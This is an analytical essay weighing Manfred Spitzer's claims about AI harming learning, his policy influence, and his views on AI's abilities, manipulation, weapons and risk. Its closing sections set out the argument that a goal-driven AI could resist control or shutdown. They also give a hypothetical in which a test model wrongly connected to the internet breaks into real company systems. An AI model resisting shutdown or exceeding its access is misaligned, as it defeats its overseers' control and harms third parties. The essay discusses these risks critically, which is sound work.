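The clearest difference was in memory. According to PPC Land's *Study reveals concerning cognitive effects of using ChatGPT for essay writing*, 83 per cent of the ChatGPT group (15 of 18 people) could not quote accurately from the essay they had just written, against 11 per cent (2 of 18) in each of the other two groups. Spitzer says that 83.3 per cent of the unaided group succeeded, but the correct figure is 89 per cent. He also leaves out the result for the search-engine group, who remembered their essays as well as the unaided group did. That result does not fit his comment on the study that computers and other digital media have long been known to harm learning.

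Other researchers doubt how much the brain recordings show. In a comment on Kosmyna's study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that such a design needs about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They also question whether reciting a sentence is a good measure of learning, since understanding the argument matters more. Kosmyna told Scientific American, in *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, that more connectivity is not necessarily good or bad, because it can mean deeper engagement or overload. Spitzer concedes that the sample is small and that the study had not completed peer review, but replies that it is certainly no evidence that AI is useful in school. He is right about that, but the study is not enough to justify a ban either.

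His source for the claim that digital media in lessons harm weak pupils most is even less relevant. In *Ill Communication* (2016), the economists Beland and Murphy compared examination results before and after schools in four English cities banned mobile phones. Results improved by about 6 per cent of a standard deviation on average and by about 14 per cent among the lowest achievers, with no significant change among the highest. The study supports keeping private phones away from easily distracted pupils, but it did not examine lessons in which teachers use digital media, let alone AI.

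Newer experiments support part of Spitzer's case. *ChatGPT acts as a “cognitive crutch” that weakens memory, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which students who studied new material with AI remembered less of it weeks later. A researcher who co-wrote seven studies with more than 10,000 participants reported in ScienceAlert that people who let a language model summarise a topic tend to gain shallower knowledge than people who use a standard Google search. However, *Learning and engaging with AI* (Marois, 2026) found no difference between chatbot and web users in a surprise memory test. How people used the tool, including whether they verified what they read, seemed to matter more than which tool they had.

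### What happens when the AI is a tutor

Two randomised experiments bear more directly on the dispute, and both were in print before Spitzer's editorial appeared. He cites neither.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Over four mathematics sessions, some classes practised with their usual notes and textbooks, some with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, and some with a tutor built on the same model. Teachers had supplied the tutor with solutions, common mistakes and hints, and its instructions were to help pupils without giving away the answer.

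During practice, pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those without AI, and pupils with the tutor scored 127 per cent higher. All of them then took an exam without any aid. Those who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI. Those who had used the tutor did about as well as the pupils without AI.

The plain chatbot's result is what Spitzer would predict. Many pupils asked it for the answer, and their good practice scores hid that they were learning less. But the tutor ran on the same language model and did no measurable harm, so the presence of AI cannot explain the damage. The tutor's result does not strongly support the SWK either, because it more than doubled practice scores but left pupils no better at mathematics than a textbook did.

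Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, did find a benefit. In their study, 194 Harvard physics students each learned one of two topics at home with an AI tutor and the other in a class built around group problem-solving, which is generally more effective than a lecture. The tutor took students step by step through solutions prepared by the teaching staff. Median test scores rose from 2.75 before the lesson to 4.5 with the tutor and 3.5 in class, so the gain was more than twice as large with the tutor. Students spent a median of 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with 60 minutes in class.

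The students were able and motivated young adults, each had only one lesson with the tutor, and the test came straight after the lesson. The result is therefore hard to apply to a class of fourteen-year-olds, but it does refute the general claim that learning with AI means learning less.

The case for using an AI tool in schools depends on whether it replaces the pupil's effort or directs it. Spitzer's theory of learning allows for correction by a teacher or a machine, so it is an argument only against tools that replace the effort.

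He could reply that pupils won't stay with the tutor when an ordinary chatbot will do their homework in seconds, and Shirky's experience suggests that many won't. Age alone may not solve this. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students' habits, found that responsible use did not come automatically with academic seniority. That is a problem for the SWK, whose age steps assume that older pupils can regulate themselves better. But keeping AI out of lessons would take away the tutor, and pupils could still use an ordinary chatbot at home.

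The wider evidence is still limited. A Stanford review, reported in Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (November 2026), found only 52 studies able to test cause and effect among 1,686 papers. Students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. Spitzer's statement that AI harms learning "according to everything we know so far" was too strong in 2025 and is more clearly so now. But schools that wait to introduce AI are not yet depriving their pupils of a proven benefit.

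### His influence on German schools

On 28 August 2025, Spitzer spoke at a meeting of experts that Saxony's education minister, Conrad Clemens, had organised in a Dresden school. By his own account, all the other speakers saw the future of schools in more digital media, above all AI, and none of them presented any data. The minister's invitation shows that Spitzer is prominent, but it is harder to show that he changed anything.

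The same day, the ministry announced a ban on mobile phones in primary schools. The ban is in the spirit of Spitzer's books, but the timing suggests that the ministry had largely decided on it before the meeting, and it concerned phones, not AI. The ministry's headline also promised more media literacy, which Spitzer says does not exist.

On AI, the ministers have gone the other way. In October 2024 their joint body, the Kultusministerkonferenz (KMK), issued recommendations for school authorities, the *Handlungsempfehlung für die Bildungsverwaltung zum Umgang mit Künstlicher Intelligenz in schulischen Bildungsprozessen*, which expressly take up the SWK's suggestions. A year later, Spitzer complained that neither the ministers nor their advisers had responded to criticism of AI in schools. The SWK mentions critics of digital media only in a footnote, which refers to Sweden's Karolinska Institute.

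In 2023, German academics also called for a moratorium on digitalisation in schools and nurseries. Spitzer's position is close to theirs, but a joint appeal is weak evidence of any one supporter's influence, and the KMK's recommendations show that the ministers did not adopt the moratorium for AI. His documented influence on AI policy in German schools is therefore slight, however well known his opinions are to parents and teachers.

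Some authorities abroad have chosen to restrict students' use of AI. In September 2026, New York City announced a ban on students' use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026).

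## What Spitzer hopes and fears from AI in society

Outside the classroom, Spitzer expects a great deal from AI. In November 2023 he published *Künstliche Intelligenz*, whose subtitle translates as "superior to humans – how AI saves and threatens us". Most of its twelve chapters are about what AI can do, in fields from chemistry to the deciphering of cuneiform. He discusses the threats mainly in the last three chapters, which cover social consequences, the military, and "rescue and threat". The final chapter's headings include earthquake prediction, wind turbines, and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

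Spitzer wrote his AI book quickly. In the preface, dated July 2023, he says that its subject took shape while he was writing and that many of his examples come from that year. The publisher advertised the book as expert knowledge against hysteria and called his early research on neural networks groundbreaking. Spitzer is more modest, saying that his first book on the subject summarised research done mainly in the United States. Reviews of the AI book by AI researchers or in the large German newspapers are hard to find, whereas *Digitale Demenz* drew many.

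### What AI does better

Spitzer calls AI superior at tasks with too many possibilities to calculate, where a network that has learned from many examples can still predict a good answer. This is a narrower claim than the subtitle suggests. His standard case is the board game Go, which by his count has more than 10^171 possibilities. AlphaGo, a network built by Google's AI company DeepMind, learned from human games and then by playing against itself, and overtook the best human players in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from games against itself and beat AlphaGo 100 games to nil.

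Working out how proteins fold is a similar problem. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the shape it folds into determines what it does. Spitzer deliberately writes that DeepMind's AlphaFold "predicts" this shape rather than computes it. By 2021 its second version was about as accurate as laboratory measurement, and DeepMind had published structures for 98.5 per cent of known human proteins.

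He calls this ability "artificial intuition" and considers it simply false that only humans have intuition. He gives examples from mathematics. Adam Wagner of Tel Aviv University had a network generate random examples, score them by how close they came to refuting a conjecture, discard the worst and learn from the best. The method failed in dozens of cases but refuted five conjectures, running on a five-year-old laptop. Spitzer grants that one could still call this fast, stupid calculation. He is more impressed by a DeepMind project in which networks found an unexpected connection between the algebraic and geometric properties of knots, which mathematicians then proved.

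Spitzer's medical evidence more often shows AI matching doctors than outperforming them. Spitzer (2021) reports in *Psychiatrie im dritten Jahrzehnt des 21. Jahrhunderts* that a smartphone with an internet connection can diagnose skin cancer as well as a dermatologist, and that software matches radiologists in screening lung scans. His clearest example of AI doing better than doctors is in choosing antibiotics for urinary infections. Doctors want a drug that works, but also want to spare the newest ones so that bacteria don't become resistant to them. In a test group of 3,629 patients, a model that predicted resistance from health records improved on doctors' decisions in both respects, reducing the use of second-choice drugs by 67 per cent and the choice of drugs that the bacteria resisted by 18 per cent.

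None of this requires a machine to be conscious, and Spitzer sets that question aside. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers that brain research would explain consciousness within 25 years, and in June 2023 he lost. Spitzer concludes that as long as nobody knows what consciousness is, any discussion of who or what has it must fail. That is too strong, since anaesthetists judge every day whether patients are conscious without an agreed theory of consciousness. But they rely on the similarity between human bodies, which doesn't help with a chatbot, and leaving the question open does little harm to a book about what AI can do.

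### Who loses their job

Spitzer considers it too pessimistic to expect AI to replace people. He thinks people who use AI will replace people who don't, and he writes in the book that this "turns out again and again". His sources in the 2021 editorial are a remark by the chemist Derek Lowe about chemists and an almost identical one by the radiologist Curtis Langlotz about radiologists. Spitzer joked there that once is never and twice is always, so the saying probably held for other fields too. He offers little evidence for the general claim beyond these two remarks.

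The saying also doesn't specify how many jobs will remain. Spitzer reports that a computer and one radiologist together are at least as good as two radiologists. A hospital that has two radiologists read every scan could then manage with one. The saying would still hold, since the remaining radiologist uses AI, but the other would lose their job.

Spitzer is not consistently optimistic. In his editorial on politics and security, he quotes a scenario for 2035 by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, in which lawyers, doctors and senior employees lose their jobs in large numbers. He calls the scenario quite plausible.

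### Truth and trust

In his editorial on ChatGPT, Spitzer judged the chatbot useless for science for two reasons. First, it had learned from language, which contains falsehoods, prejudices and outdated facts, so whether a given answer was true was a matter of luck. It even invented references. Second, nobody could understand how it reached its answers, because they came from 175 billion connection weights. Science depends on open methods, he argued, and therefore cannot use such software.

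The second reason would rule out much of the AI he admires. He describes a network that learned to predict deaths over twelve years from chest X-rays, largely from the position of the shoulder blades, and adds that nobody knows why this works. He also cites the journal *Nature*'s January 2023 rules. But those rules only bar chatbots from being listed as authors and require researchers to declare any use of them, which implies that researchers may use them.

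In the same editorial, Spitzer cites a comparison in which ChatGPT repaired 31 of 40 faulty computer programs, while two other tools managed about half. He concluded that ChatGPT is very useful when truth doesn't matter, or when one can see at once whether the result works. By this better test, AI has since become useful to science in a way he did not foresee. hpd's *Künstliche Intelligenz: Werkzeug, Partner oder Bedrohung?* (2026) mentions an AI that solves hundreds of the most demanding mathematical problems. Mathematicians can check a proof step by step, so they don't have to trust the AI that produced it.

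Most writing has no such check, so Spitzer's concern about trust is more convincing there. A person who boards a plane or takes a medicine can't verify everything first and has to trust that someone else has. Spitzer argues that a text of any importance therefore needs an author who takes responsibility for it, which a machine cannot do.

### How a chatbot could shape beliefs

Spitzer bases his account of manipulation on how readily people trust machines. He starts with a 1944 experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short cartoon of two triangles and a circle moving about. Most viewers described a man threatening a woman and a second man trying to protect her. Clifford Nass of Stanford later asked people to rate a computer's performance. They gave kinder ratings on that same computer than on paper or another machine, much as people are less critical of someone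 to their face. By 2016, a quarter of a million people had proposed marriage to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Some were surely joking, but "thank you" was also among the words people said to it most often.

For the next steps he follows *How AI can distort human beliefs*, a 2023 paper in *Science* by the psychologist Celeste Kidd and the computer scientist Abeba Birhane. People form stronger beliefs when they think the source is knowledgeable. They ask a chatbot when they are unsure and curious, and even a wrong answer makes them less so. They then interpret what they hear later in light of that answer, so a correction has less effect. Because a machine seems to have no opinions, they don't suspect that its answer contains prejudices from its training or, in a personalised search, their own. AI-generated text also spreads across the internet and is used to train the next models, which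 repeat and reinforce the errors.

Each step is plausible, but the evidence for them differs. Nass's participants were polite to a computer, which doesn't show that they believed it. An answer also doesn't have lasting influence just because it comes first. If someone averaged ten sources, the first would sway them most when they read it, but it would end up counting for a tenth, like the others. The first answer keeps its advantage only if people stop looking or discount what comes later. That may well happen, but it also happens with teachers and newspapers. It entrenches true answers as firmly as false ones, so the harm a chatbot does this way depends largely on how often it is wrong.

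Spitzer's best example of AI persuading people is Project Debater, an IBM system that debated two human opponents in 2018. The audience thought it spoke less well than its opponents but conveyed more information, and it was more persuasive in one of the two debates.

But listeners at a debate know that each side wants to win them over, whereas Spitzer fears influence that people don't notice. He is also mainly concerned with people who don't yet have an opinion. To test his mechanism directly, researchers could give such people a wrong answer from a chatbot, correct it later, and compare the result with what happens when the same error comes from a search engine or a person.

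Spitzer's conclusion about schools goes beyond his source. Kidd and Birhane called for research into how AI affects children's beliefs, because children know less and are more inclined to see technology as human. Spitzer presents this call for research as a finding, stating that *Science* had shown how dangerous language models in schools are.

If the mechanism is real, it should also worry him in medicine. He told Moroder that most brain scanners already come with AI that delivers a finding along with the image, so the radiologist only has to look it over. The radiologist, too, then gets a confident first answer from a machine. Expert knowledge should offer some protection, but researchers would need experiments to find out how much it offers at the end of a long shift.

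### Weapons, crime and corporate power

Spitzer was writing about military AI before ChatGPT appeared. In *Digital, automatisch*, Spitzer (2021) cites reports on an Israeli drone swarm in Gaza and on drones that may have attacked people in Libya without human control. He also cites an article on simulations in which military robots did worse when humans kept interrupting them, and another in which an American general warned that drone swarms were becoming too fast for humans to fight. Together these reports imply that an army that has a person approve every attack may lose to one that doesn't, so each side has a reason to remove the person whom Spitzer would hold responsible.

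Spitzer argues that AI makes crime easier. A chatbot that helps people write programs also helps would-be attackers who can't program. It can produce large amounts of disinformation aimed at particular groups, and image generators can add convincing photographs. In April 2023 the German magazine *Die Aktuelle* advertised a first interview with the racing driver Michael Schumacher, who had not appeared in public for years. Readers learned only inside the magazine that AI had invented his answers. The publisher dismissed the editor. Spitzer insists that the AI can't be guilty in such cases because machines are not persons, and that there is an action, and someone to blame for it, only when people use them.

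Spitzer's concern about companies comes largely from Bremmer and Suleyman. Most countries can't afford to develop the most advanced AI, so a handful of private firms decide how it develops, whatever politicians do. A trained model is also just a very large set of numbers, so people can copy, steal and pass it on far more easily than a nuclear weapon. Regulation therefore gets harder the longer governments wait. The argument is persuasive, though Suleyman co-founded DeepMind and is hardly neutral on how governments should treat AI firms. Spitzer is blunter, and wonders why academics don't simply refuse to use large digital companies' products in their work.

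He ends the book with a section headed "Regulation: the principle of responsibility", a phrase the philosopher Hans Jonas made famous as the title of a 1979 book. Jonas argued that technology had given people power over the living conditions of distant generations, and that with so much at stake they should give bad forecasts more weight than good ones. In 2023 the publisher wrote that AI was spreading without any regulation. The European Union adopted its AI Act the following year, but the act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, which are one of Spitzer's greatest fears.

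### Dangerous people or dangerous machines

In his editorial on politics and security, Spitzer writes that we should worry less about AI than about what people might use it for. According to the publisher's summary of the audiobook, he dismisses the idea that a general AI might become conscious or destroy humanity as "science fiction". By contrast, in May 2023 more than 350 researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and the heads of DeepMind and of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

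His case rests on people's ability to control AI. He quotes Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who says that it is easy to keep AI out of critical systems. Engineers need only make sure that nobody connects it to the red button. Criminals and armies, by contrast, already exist and have reasons to use AI. Some specialists still see AI much as he does. In hpd's *Gegenwärtige KI ist nur ein gefährliches Spielzeug in der Hand des Menschen* (2026), the neuroinformatics researcher Christoph von der Malsburg calls current AI merely a dangerous toy in human hands and argues that machines without roots in a physical and social world can't develop real autonomy.

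Those who warn of AI itself fear a system that is very good at pursuing a goal its makers specified badly. Such a system could come to resist control without turning evil or becoming conscious, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more access and resources, and harder to reach once someone has switched the system off. In his remark about science fiction, Spitzer treats consciousness and catastrophe as one subject, but the argument requires only that AI be competent, which he readily grants. He also replies to the statement by pointing out that ChatGPT is just an unreliable chatbot, although the signatories were warning about what later systems might do.

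He gives their concern some weight. He finds it disturbing that, in a survey mentioned in the book, 36 per cent of researchers on language processing thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as a nuclear war this century. According to an interview by Heil in *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who signed a similar appeal in 2023, knew very well why people misjudge unfamiliar risks on a large scale. Jonas's principle of giving more weight to forecasts of bad outcomes also rules out dismissing extinction just because it sounds like a film.

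Harm can also arise when neither the machine nor its user intends it. As hpd notes, AI models carrying out everyday tasks find methods that cross legal and moral limits. For example, a company testing how well a model can break into computers might tell the model that it is in a simulation. If a configuration error has connected the model to the internet, it could break into the systems of a real business.

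Spitzer could fairly say that people chose the task in this hypothetical case, gave the model its tools and made the configuration error. The case doesn't require a machine with plans of its own, and it doesn't threaten humanity. But nobody wanted the intrusion, so there is no malicious user to stop. The testers also don't know what they have connected the model to. This would weaken Wachter's reassurance, because keeping AI away from the red button is easy only for people who know what they have connected it to.

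One of Spitzer's own real examples also does not fit his division between harmless machines and dangerous people. In the ChatGPT editorial he describes an American health-care algorithm that used past spending to estimate how much care patients needed. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on black patients than on others who were just as ill, so the algorithm systematically rated black patients as healthier than they were. It predicted costs as its makers had intended, and apparently nobody meant any harm.

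The two views call for different precautions. If the danger comes from malicious people, companies should screen their customers and block criminal requests, and governments should pursue those who get through. These measures would not stop an accidental intrusion or correct a biased algorithm. Under Spitzer's principle that people must answer for what machines do, a court could still decide whom to hold liable afterwards, but preventing such harm requires testing and containing the systems themselves, even when all their users mean well.
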